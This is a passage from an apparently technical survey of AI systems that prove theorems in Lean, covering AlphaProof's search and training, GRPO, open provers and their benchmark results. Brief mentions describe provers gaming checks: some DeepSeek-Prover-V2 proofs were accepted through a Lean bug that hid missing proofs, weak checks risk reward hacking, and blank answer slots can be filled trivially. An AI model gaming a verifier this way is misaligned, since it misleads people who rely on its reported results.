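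With the published settings, the policy's probabilities barely affect the weight each tactic gets. A tactic with a probability of 50 percent gets a weight only about 3 percent higher than one with a probability of 0.1 percent. The policy therefore matters mainly because it proposes the tactics, and the choice among them depends mostly on the value estimates.

The number of possible tactics is unlimited, unlike the number of legal moves in chess, so six tactics may not include the right one. The search therefore adds six more, but only at states that it visits often. With the published settings, it adds the second batch after about 2,150 visits to a state.

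### When every subgoal needs a proof

At an ordinary state, one successful tactic is enough, but after a split, every subgoal needs a proof. AlphaProof represents the split with an AND node, where the search replaces Q(a) with 1 − Q(a) to favor the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. If the branches seem to need 3 and 5 tactics, the search normally starts with the one that seems to need 5, because proving the easier branch doesn't help if the harder one can't be proved. The search again passes the minimum value over the branches back up the tree.

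AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and doesn't commit to any step until it has a complete proof. It can do this because a prover has no opponent and can return to any earlier state, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies.

### Learning to write Lean

Before reinforcement learning, Hubert and colleagues trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of publicly available code and mathematics. By learning to predict and fill in missing text, as ordinary language models do, the network became generally familiar with programming and mathematical writing. The researchers excluded all Lean code from this stage so that the network couldn't memorize solutions to the test problems.

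Lean first appeared in the next stage of training, which used about 300,000 pairs from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each pair consists of a state and the tactic that a person used there. The policy learned to imitate the tactic, and the value learned to estimate the number of steps left. This stage took only about 10 TPU days. A TPU day is one day of work by one TPU, a Google chip for running neural networks.

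Imitation could improve the prover only up to a point, and further practice required problems to solve. In Go, self-play produces varied games from the same empty board, but a theorem prover needs many different theorems as starting positions. People had written far fewer competition problems in Lean than in ordinary language.

### Eighty million statements

The solution was autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro language model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. The second number is so much larger because the system made several different translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved.

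Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini used these examples to generate explanations for other translations, which gave a training set of about 7,000 examples. The translation model then produced new translations of problems that experts had already translated. A version of AlphaProof limited to little compute tried to prove each new translation equivalent to the expert one. Those it proved equivalent were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

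This test is useful but can accept wrong translations, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent even if they mean different things. If the low-budget prover can solve the problem outright, an unrelated easy theorem could pass as a correct translation.

Human experts therefore measured translation accuracy separately. Before the 2024 Olympiad, the system correctly translated 60 percent of 50 representative IMO problems when it submitted one translation for each. It got 81.3 percent of the algebra problems right and 76.9 percent of the number theory problems, but only 33.3 percent in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. It also correctly translated 64 percent of 50 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The system used majority voting, syntax checks and quick attempts at proof or disproof to achieve these results.

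Autoformalization took about 100,000 TPU days over the whole project, more than the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Why a wrong translation can still help

A translator that gets 40 percent of Olympiad problems wrong can still produce useful training data, because the prover can try to prove or disprove any well-formed statement. Lean can check the result whether or not the statement matches the original problem.

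Suppose the original problem is to show that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is always even. It might be mistranslated as the statement that the product is always divisible by 4. This is false, since 1 × 2 = 2, but a prover that finds the counterexample learns something about finding counterexamples. The problem might also be mistranslated as the statement that the product of two even numbers is even. This is true and easier to prove than the original, but its proof still contains tactics that could be useful elsewhere.

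Mistranslations that contain contradictory assumptions are less useful, because the prover can derive anything from them. Training on thousands of such problems would mostly teach it to look for contradictions. AlphaProof limits this effect by spending little time on problems it has mastered.

This tolerance applies only to practice. For the Olympiad, where the original question mattered, humans wrote the formal statements.

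### Choosing problems and learning from successes

A program called the matchmaker picks each statement the prover works on, decides with equal probability whether the task is to prove or disprove it, and limits the number of simulations.

The random assignment matters because many of the machine-made statements are false. By trying both to prove and to disprove statements, the prover can get a verified result from a false statement as well as a true one. Some statements remain undecided because neither attempt succeeds.

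The matchmaker gives a selection weight of 1 to statements that are new, that the prover has tried fewer than eight times, or that it solves only some of the time. Statements still unsolved after eight attempts get 0.1, and those proved 12 times in a row get 0.001. AlphaProof never retries a statement it has disproved. As the prover improves, it starts to solve some previously unsolved statements some of the time, which raises their weight from 0.1 to 1.

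The search budget also adjusts. A problem starts with 250 simulations, and each recent failure multiplies that number by 1.17, up to a maximum of 16,000, which takes 27 failures to reach. Hard problems therefore gradually receive far more search without taking over the run.

When an attempt succeeds, the system extracts the states and tactics in the proof and adds them to a store of training examples. The policy learns to predict the tactic that worked in each state, and the value function learns to predict the return. Failed attempts affect the matchmaker's records but do not change the network. About 90 percent of each training batch comes from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs, and the rest comes from Mathlib.

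AlphaProof's policy learns by imitating proofs found by a search that is stronger than the policy alone. The improved policy then makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. In the plain method described earlier, the reward instead directly raises the probability of a successful attempt.

The main phase took about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. By the end, only a fraction of the training statements remained undecided. The network also needed less search. The final version solved about 30 percent of past IMO problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations.

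### Training on a single problem

When even a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains further on a set of problems built around that one. Hubert and colleagues call this method test-time reinforcement learning.

Gemini first writes variants of the target, such as special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. If the target concerns all functions with some property, for example, one variant might add the assumption that the function is increasing, and another might be to find only its value at zero. A separate program creates more variants by systematically changing the assumptions and the conclusion. Promising variants then become starting points for others, for up to 15 rounds, until the target has hundreds of thousands of them. Lean checks only that the variants are well-formed, so many may be false or irrelevant.

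A copy of the trained network then goes through the same cycle of search, verification and learning on this narrower set. It can prove easier variants before it can prove the target, and the tactics it learns from them may be the ones required for the target. The matchmaker raises budgets faster here, doubling them after each failure. Once AlphaProof proves the target, it stops working on the variants.

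Test-time training gives the prover a way around the problem of zero reward, but it can use hundreds of TPU days on a single theorem, and the resulting specialist may have little further use. The training compute in the main phase, by contrast, helps with every theorem the network later proves.

### Results by budget

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems that experts had formalized by hand. MiniF2F-test contains high-school competition problems, in a version the researchers had corrected. Formal-imo contains 258 past IMO problems and leaves out pure geometry, because Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state it. PutnamBench-test contains 189 undergraduate competition problems. The budgets below are averages per problem and do not include the earlier training.

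| Method and budget | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best competing result the paper gives for PutnamBench-test was 5.3 percent, so AlphaProof was far ahead even with two minutes per problem. Its Putnam score with the largest budget was double its score with the smallest, but the largest budget used 360,000 times as much computation.

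Performance also depended heavily on the subject. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7 percent of the IMO number theory problems and 72.6 percent of the algebra, but only 20.3 percent of the combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so the prover may have had less useful training in that subject, though combinatorics could just be harder to handle in Lean.

These scores come from an easier task than the one human contestants face. Many competition problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, but the formal statements in that set include the answer, according to its documentation, *The formal-imo benchmark*. The PutnamBench problems printed with AlphaProof's proofs also include it. One asks contestants to calculate an integral, but its Lean version gives the value, 3π/8, and the prover only has to show that this is correct.

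Later systems have gone well beyond these results. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two Lean agents that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition and another system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The Olympiad was a better test of whether AlphaProof could handle new problems, because the researchers stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the organizers released the questions. Human experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. The judges had agreed to the translation because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve the problems, and because human contestants also receive them in their own languages.

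Translating the problems was difficult enough that the experts failed to produce a satisfactory version of Problem 5, a combinatorics problem, on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on Problems 1, 2 and 6, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

Those three problems all required an answer, which the experts left blank this time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, generated 500 candidate answers for each problem. AlphaProof then spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong ones for Problem 1 and 98 percent for Problem 2, but only 7 percent for Problem 6.

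The low figure for Problem 6 probably reflects the structure of the question. *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) states the problem in terms of functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, either f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). Contestants have to find the smallest c for which f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than c different values. The answer is 2. A prover can refute the candidate 3 only by showing that some smaller number works, which is the hard half of the problem, and refuting 1 requires finding a function for which the expression takes two values, which is also difficult.

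AlphaProof had to supply the answer to Problem 6 itself, although the published Lean statement already contains the number 2. When Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, announced the results to the Lean community in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the mathematician Heather Macbeth asked about this. Wieser confirmed that the statements had a blank for the answer and added that the team had prevented AlphaProof from filling it with something that changed the type of the equation. A blank can still be filled in ways that evade the question. If the problem is "find all numbers with this property", the answer "the set of all numbers with this property" makes a true theorem with a trivial proof, so somebody still has to judge whether the answer is a real one.

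With the answers in place, AlphaProof needed 2 to 3 days of test-time training for each of the three problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system that doesn't use Lean, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, gave all four solutions full marks. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a score of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Only five human contestants had solved Problem 6.

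The medal comparison is generous, given the extra time and the human translation. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, joked in the discussion that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. Scientific American reported that Gowers still called the result well beyond what automatic provers could do before. He also expected the times to come down.

### Proofs that no person would write

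The finished proofs puzzled the Lean experts who read them. Floris van Doorn called them "incredibly ugly". The proof of Problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12, before introducing any variables. The whole substantive argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial. Humans wrote the explanatory comments in the published versions.

According to the *Nature* paper, DeepMind rewarded AlphaProof for shorter proofs, but measured length by the number of tactics. Each tactic receives a reward of −1, whether it is a single word or a line packed with nested commands. One of AlphaProof's proofs, for a difficult inequality from the 2020 IMO, has only two top-level tactics. The first applies a standard inequality between averages, and the second calls an automated procedure with a list of hints. By this measure the proof is excellent, though a person may need some time to see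 why it works.

Lean developer Kim Morrison took the strange style as a sign that AlphaProof was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to a language model reading human proofs. This fits the training data, since by the main phase nine in ten examples came from the prover's own successes. The only check on these examples was Lean's, which tests whether a proof is valid and not whether it is readable.

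The scripts can also stop working. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Timothy Chow reported an error when running one of the published Putnam proofs. Another user explained that a tactic in the proof had changed substantially since AlphaProof wrote it. Checking the script as printed therefore requires the version of Lean and Mathlib for which AlphaProof wrote it.

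## Rewarding whole proofs: open prover models

AlphaProof consults Lean after every tactic, but most provers that the public can download are simpler. A language model reads a formal statement, writes a complete proof, and submits it to Lean once. Baldur, a 2023 prover for Isabelle, pioneered this approach, which suits any language model because the model only has to turn one text into another. The drawback, as Kripner and Straka (2026) point out in *NanoProof*, is that the model never sees which goals remain after each tactic, so it has to keep track of them as it writes.

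A verdict on a complete proof is also a sparse reward, meaning that it gives the model very little information to learn from. A forty-line proof with one mistake in line 39 earns 0, the same as gibberish.

### Expert iteration

The oldest way to learn from this verdict is expert iteration. The prover attempts many theorems, the checker rejects the failed proofs, and the network trains on the accepted ones as it would on human-written proofs. The improved network then makes the next round of attempts and proves some theorems it couldn't before.

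OpenAI's GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever described in 2020, was an early language-model prover that improved by training on its own results. It wrote proofs one step at a time in Metamath, an older proof system. OpenAI researchers applied expert iteration to Lean in 2022. AlphaProof's training cycle follows the same pattern with a much stronger search.

Basic expert iteration ignores rejected attempts and gives every accepted proof the same weight. Suppose a prover attempts two theorems eight times each, and proves the easy one seven times and the hard one once. The training set then gains seven proofs of the theorem the prover could already handle and only one of the theorem it had more to learn from.

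### Comparing attempts at the same theorem

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, addresses both weaknesses. The model writes a group of G attempts at one theorem, and Lean gives each attempt a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. The method then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Aᵢ is the *advantage* of attempt i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

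Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and Lean accepts 2. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each accepted proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

The advantages feed into the quantity that training maximizes. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give a version that amounts to

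L(θ) = mean over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(π_θ, π_ref).

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated network divided by its probability under the network that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an accepted proof adds nothing more to L once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and a rejected one adds nothing more once it is 0.8 times as likely. This prevents eight attempts from changing the network too much at once. The last term penalizes the network for differing from a reference version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty.

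PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, so it doesn't need a second network, but the average is informative only when the attempts have different outcomes.

### Why difficulty matters

If Lean rejects all 8 long attempts at a theorem, or accepts all 8, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

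When Lean accepts a share q of the attempts, the formula gives accepted proofs an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and rejected ones −√(q/(1 − q)). Ignoring the signs, the advantages in the group add up to 2G√(q(1 − q)), a rough measure of how hard one theorem pushes on the network. For groups of 8 this gives:

| Accepted | Advantage of an accepted proof | Advantage of a rejected proof | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
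| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

GRPO corrects the imbalance in expert iteration by giving a lone success on a hard theorem about seven times the weight of a success on a theorem that the model proves in seven of eight attempts. A theorem's total effect on the model's update is greatest when half the attempts succeed.

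A group is wasted unless it is mixed, with both successful and failed attempts. If each of the eight attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. That is 99 percent for p = 0.5 and 57 percent for p = 0.1, but only 8 percent for p = 0.01 and 0.8 percent for p = 0.001.

Developers therefore look for problems that the current model solves some of the time. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran 8 attempts at each problem and kept it only if between 1 and 5 succeeded. The formula alone would not justify excluding problems with 6 successes, which update the model as strongly as those with 2, but a model that already solves a problem three times in four has less left to learn from it. AlphaProof's matchmaker served the same purpose by spending little time on theorems that the prover always or never solved.

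The set of suitable problems changes as the model improves, and at some point there are too few of them. Developers can then write new problems or find ways to help the model occasionally solve the hard ones.

### How researchers measure these provers

Most published scores come from two benchmarks. One of them, MiniF2F, has 488 formal statements, half of them for testing, from high-school contests ranging from the American AMC and AIME to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Several teams have published corrected versions of it, so small differences in scores between papers may not mean much.

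*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains hand-translated problems from the Putnam, the leading mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America; 672 of them are in Lean. The contest's median score is usually zero out of 120. About 60 percent of the original problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The benchmark stores these answers separately, so a tester can either supply them or make the prover find them.

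One of the easiest problems asks for a proof that every composite number can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, with x, y and z positive whole numbers. If the number is ab, with a and b both at least 2, then x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 works. Once a prover supplies these values, Lean's automated algebra can complete the proof. OpenAI's GPT-4o found this proof in 2024, but it solved no other problem in Lean, with ten attempts at each. All the methods that Tsoukalas and colleagues tested solved a combined total of less than 1 percent of the benchmark.

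Researchers usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A high k can hide a low success rate per attempt. A model that proves a theorem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail with 32 attempts but almost always succeed with 8192.

### Getting the first success

The simplest way to make a hard theorem provable is to split it up. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek released in 2025, was trained partly on proofs built in this way. DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3 first outlined a proof as a series of intermediate claims. A small outline might look like this:

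```
theorem product (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : x + y = 10) (h₂ : x - y = 4) : x * y = 21 := by
  have hx : x = 7 := by sorry
  have hy : y = 3 := by sorry
  rw [hx, hy]
  norm_num
```

Each `have` line states a claim and leaves its proof as `sorry`. Lean can already check that the two claims are enough to prove the theorem. A smaller prover then tries to prove each claim separately, and its proofs replace the `sorry` placeholders.

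Proving lemmas one at a time can save many attempts. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas and the model proves each one 10 percent of the time. If it has to prove all five in the same attempt, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If it can work on them separately, it needs about 10 attempts for each, or 50 altogether. The outline still has to be good, because a false or useless claim in it makes the rest of the work pointless.

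Ren and colleagues combined the finished proofs with V3's informal reasoning and trained the new model on the result before starting reinforcement learning. The largest version has 671 billion parameters and solves 82.4 percent of miniF2F at pass@32. (Some accepted answers from the 7-billion-parameter version relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0 that hid missing proofs, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents.)

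Kimina-Prover, also from 2025, spends longer on each attempt. Wang and colleagues, from the nonprofit Project Numina and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it to reason at length in ordinary language mixed with fragments of Lean before writing the final proof. The model can test and abandon ideas during this reasoning, but a false start in the proof itself is an error. The 72-billion-parameter preview solved 68.9 percent of miniF2F at pass@32, and a later model of about the same size solved 84.0 percent.

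Reasoning makes each attempt require more compute. Pythagoras-Prover, a later model that also reasons first, writes about 18,700 tokens per attempt on PutnamBench. Long attempts are also harder to train on. Leang and colleagues limited their training examples to 8,192 tokens. They removed the reasoning from longer examples and kept the proof, but discarded the example if the proof alone was too long.

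Goedel-Prover-V2, which Lin and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere released later in 2025, can also use Lean's error messages to try to repair its failed proofs. This self-correction raises the 32-billion-parameter version's score from 88.1 to 90.4 percent on miniF2F at pass@32, and from 43 to 57 solved problems on PutnamBench.

Whether correction is the best use of the computing time is less clear. The model has to read its earlier attempts along with the errors, and each new token draws on all the text before it. Leang and colleagues estimate the cost of writing a tokens after an input of m tokens as

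m·a + a(a + 1)/2.

By this measure, one Goedel-Prover-V2 attempt with its corrections counts as nearly six fresh attempts by Pythagoras-Prover. With about the same total computation, Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 PutnamBench problems by starting over each time, and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with corrections. The two-problem difference is too small to show that restarting is better, particularly since the models were also trained differently, but the result suggests that correction loses much of its advantage once its extra computation is counted. Leang and colleagues suspect that a model correcting itself often keeps a mistake from its first attempt, whereas a fresh attempt might avoid it.

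Lin and colleagues also generated training problems of increasing difficulty, to keep the model training on problems at the edge of its ability. As training leads a model to favor what has worked, its attempts become more alike, so additional attempts are less likely to find something new. A third technique, averaging the parameters of different versions of the model, restored some of the variety.

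Jiangjie Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Seed-Prover 1.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, to work as an agent, so it no longer has to produce the proof in one piece. It can propose a lemma, have Lean check it, search Mathlib, or run a calculation, and once it has proved a lemma, it can use it in later steps. The final verdict still determines whether the theorem counts as solved, but Seed-Prover 1.5 chooses what to check and when, and it gets information from Lean throughout the attempt, much as AlphaProof does.

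This brought by far the largest improvement. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 581 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, compared with about 330 for the first Seed-Prover and 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2. It was also allowed much more compute, ten days on an Nvidia H20 chip per problem, so the training method doesn't explain all of the improvement. The model also solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *MerLean-Prover* (2026). Those problems were too new for it to have memorized.

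### Rewarding individual tactics

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a proof fails at its thirtieth tactic, training also makes the 29 sound tactics before it less likely. Yet Lean reports where the error occurred, so a finer-grained reward would need almost no extra computation.

Kim and Yun turned these error locations into a reward for each tactic. In a successful proof, every tactic gets 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all those after it get −0.1. Later tactics count as failures even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model generated them as if the earlier step had worked.

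The method subtracts the group's average reward from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the ordinary advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, and therefore reflects the main decision. In the example with 2 successes out of 8, the first tokens end up with these advantages:

- In an accepted proof: 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = 2.48
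- Before the first error in a rejected proof: −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25) = −0.88
- From the first error onward: −0.58 + (−0.1 − 0.25) = −0.93

The sound tactics in a failed proof still lose probability, but slightly less than the faulty ones. The method makes more of a difference when all 8 attempts fail. Ordinary GRPO then gives no signal, while this method gives the sound tactics −0.05 and the others −0.1, so the model learns something about what to avoid but still nothing about what would work.

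Kim and Yun tested this on STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover trained by generating conjectures and trying to prove them. The new method raised its miniF2F score at pass@64 by 2.5 points, from 56.7 to 59.2 percent, while GRPO with only the whole-proof reward raised it by 1.2 points. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the new method gained 1.4 points at pass@32 but lost 0.1 at pass@64.

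The gain of 2.5 points is about six problems out of 244. It's also uncertain how much of it comes from distinguishing sound tactics from faulty ones. When Kim and Yun gave both the same penalty, the model still scored 58.7 percent on miniF2F, although its ProofNet results were less consistent. The experiment used older models that wrote proofs without long reasoning. In a model that writes thousands of words before its first tactic, the tactic rewards would apply to only a small part of the output.

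A 5-second time limit for checking each proof gave the worst results of the limits tested, because too many valid proofs ran out of time. But limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes gave better results than 30. Kim and Yun think that a tighter limit favors short, direct proofs, and that a model trained on these does better on new problems. The time limit therefore affects the style of proof a model learns as well as the compute needed to train it.

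### Smaller provers

Pythagoras-Prover, which has versions with 4 and 32 billion parameters, was the strongest open whole-proof model in mid-2026. All scores in the table come from Leang and colleagues, who took most of the older ones from the original papers. The number of attempts is in parentheses, and "corrected" means the model could revise its proofs.

| Prover | Parameters | MiniF2F, pass@32 | MiniF2F, best | PutnamBench, of 672 |
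|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) | 47 (1,024) |
| Kimina-Prover | 70 billion | 84.0% | 92.2% (test-time training) | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 90.4% (corrected) | 92.6% (1,024, corrected) | 86 (184, corrected) |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | 86.1% | 89.8% (2,048) | – |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) | 93 (2,048) |

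The 4-billion-parameter model beats a DeepSeek model about 167 times its size, partly because it learned from a strong teacher, Goedel-Prover-V2. For many of its training examples, Leang and colleagues had Goedel-Prover-V2 write two proofs for each statement and kept the statement if Lean accepted at least one. The small model was cheap to train partly because other researchers had already paid to train Goedel-Prover-V2.

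The statements came from existing collections of ordinary mathematics problems. A translation model converted each one to Lean, and another step translated it back into English so that a comparison with the original could catch mistakes. When a translation or proof failed, a language model wrote simpler versions of the problem that targeted the kind of error Lean reported. This produced about 800,000 examples with verified proofs, and the prover was trained on them in order of difficulty.

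Checking so many proofs took a lot of computation, so Leang and colleagues skipped full checking in the next stage. They had a language model write five variants of each statement, including a simpler one, a more general one and a useful lemma. Pythagoras-Prover then wrote one proof for each variant. A quick check confirmed that the output referred to the right statement, but Lean didn't check whether the proof was valid. Lean later checked a random sample of 2,000 proofs and accepted 87.8 percent.

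The final round of training thus included many invalid proofs. That is tolerable when the model only imitates examples, most of which are good, and when Lean still checks every proof at test time. Such a weak check would be riskier in reinforcement learning, where it could lead to reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning ran for a single pass over the problems and brought only modest gains, which Leang and colleagues attribute to the quality of the earlier training data. Kim and Yun also found little benefit from the whole-proof reward alone, and no improvement in some tests. In both projects, Lean seems to have contributed more by filtering proofs for the model to imitate than by supplying a reward for reinforcement learning. Seed-Prover 1.5 may be the exception, since its developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

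Leang and colleagues also tried generating proofs by diffusion, which starts with blanked-out text and fills it in over several rounds. Their version blanked out whole tactics so the model couldn't guess part of a tactic from the rest. It wrote proofs 2.58 times as fast as the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model but solved only 63.3 percent of miniF2F.

NanoProof tests whether a university group can rebuild something like AlphaProof. It searches tactic by tactic, as AlphaProof does, but this section includes it because it is open and low-cost. Kripner and Straka trained the network from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. The network then practiced on about 97,000 machine-translated problems for 45 hours on a single machine with eight graphics processors, while two other machines ran Lean.

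NanoProof solved 50.8 percent of miniF2F at pass@16. AlphaProof solved more than 96 percent with two minutes of search per problem, but NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. NanoProof also beat two earlier provers of the same kind, using roughly 1/90 of the computation of HyperTree Proof Search and 1/7 of that of ABEL. These ratios are estimates, since some of the other developers did not disclose how much computation they used.

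NanoProof discards tactics that lead back to a goal the prover is already trying to prove, because these made up 18 percent of otherwise valid tactics in one run. The network also tended to suggest the same tactic several times, and forcing more variety in the first token raised the score by 2 points in short searches.

NanoProof isn't strong enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems. Provers that start from a large language model score much higher, but Kripner and Straka estimate that training the underlying language model takes about a thousand times as much computation as their entire project. Most accounts of how much computation an efficient prover needs leave out this training.

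### What is open

Developers use the word "open" for different kinds of release. Other people can run a model and train it further if they have its weights. They also need the training data to check whether it included the test problems, and the training code to repeat the work.

DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 but not its training data. The Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 teams also released weights, along with other material that later projects have used. Pythagoras-Prover and NanoProof were both trained on problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, a public collection associated with Kimina-Prover, and Leang and colleagues also used Goedel's translation model and training examples. ByteDance has not released the weights of Seed-Prover 1.5.

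The Pythagoras-Prover release includes the models, the data and a new benchmark. The NanoProof release is the most complete, with weights, data, the software for extracting proofs from Mathlib, and the full training code. Kripner and Straka say that stronger provers are released with neither data nor training code. That is too sweeping, given what Leang and colleagues released a few months earlier, but NanoProof is still the only prover of AlphaProof's type that others can rebuild from start to finish.

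### The benchmarks in autumn 2026

Both benchmarks are now close to useless for ranking the best systems. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) call miniF2F effectively solved, and the first Seed-Prover had already reached 99.6 percent on it in 2025.

High scores on miniF2F depend partly on the exact wording of its problems. Leang and colleagues altered the test statements, for instance by changing numbers or generalizing a claim, and every prover they tested did worse. Goedel-Prover-V2 lost 4.5 points and the smaller Pythagoras-Prover lost 2.9. Some of the altered problems may be harder, and Pythagoras-Prover had an advantage because it had trained on variants produced by a similar method. Still, the losses are small enough to rule out memorization as the main reason for the high scores.

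PutnamBench took a little longer to solve completely. Aleph Prover led in January 2026 with 668 problems solved, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Aleph solved the rest by August, and by the end of September, Asher and colleagues counted five systems that had solved all 672. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) lists the reported costs of four of them, along with several systems that did not solve every problem. The last row adds Pythagoras-Prover for comparison.

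| System | Solved | Reported resources per problem |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, using DeepSeek V4 | 672 | $0.17 |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, using Claude Opus 5 | 672 | $4.72 |
| Humanfia, using GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 | $44.50 |
| Aleph Prover | 672 | $74 |
| Goedel-Architect | 642 | $5.80 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion parameters | 93 | 2,048 attempts |

Midas Prover produced the fifth complete result and had to find the answers itself, while the other four provers received the answers and only had to prove them correct.

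The systems differ greatly in cost, though they didn't all use the same version of the benchmark. At 17 cents per problem, all of PutnamBench costs about $114, while Aleph's run cost almost $50,000. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average of six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean per problem, and a maximum cost of $1,469 for a single proof. The company also had to correct 28 faulty problem statements.

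A perfect score doesn't show how a system would do on unfamiliar mathematics. Putnam problems and their solutions have circulated in ordinary language for decades, so a model may reproduce the idea of a proof from its training data and only have to write it in Lean. Lwin blocked access to reference solutions during the test, but notes that this can't rule out exposure during training. Lean's developers now host a harder benchmark, lean-eval, where Lean users can submit new problems as well as solutions.

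Leang and colleagues solved 93 PutnamBench problems, which they described as the best open-source result, but that holds only among models that write complete proofs by themselves. Goedel-Architect, which splits a theorem into lemmas and has an open-weight prover work on them in parallel, solved 642. Three of the five perfect scores came from general-purpose language models that used Lean as a tool, and Logical Intelligence describes Aleph as software that coordinates calls to such models.

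## Checking without prover training: general models that use Lean

If a general-purpose language model can solve all of PutnamBench by writing Lean, reading the error messages and trying again, it's unclear why anyone should still train a network specifically to prove theorems. Google DeepMind was well placed to investigate this question because it had both a specialized prover and a strong general model.

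*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework for agents that write Lean proofs. An agent here is a program that lets a language model act repeatedly, for instance by editing a file, and gives it the result of each action. The agents use Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, to write the proofs.

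### The file and its editable regions

The user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Special comments mark the regions that the agent may change. Problem 125 on a public list of more than 1,200 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators looks roughly like this:

```
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- (room for definitions and lemmas)
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

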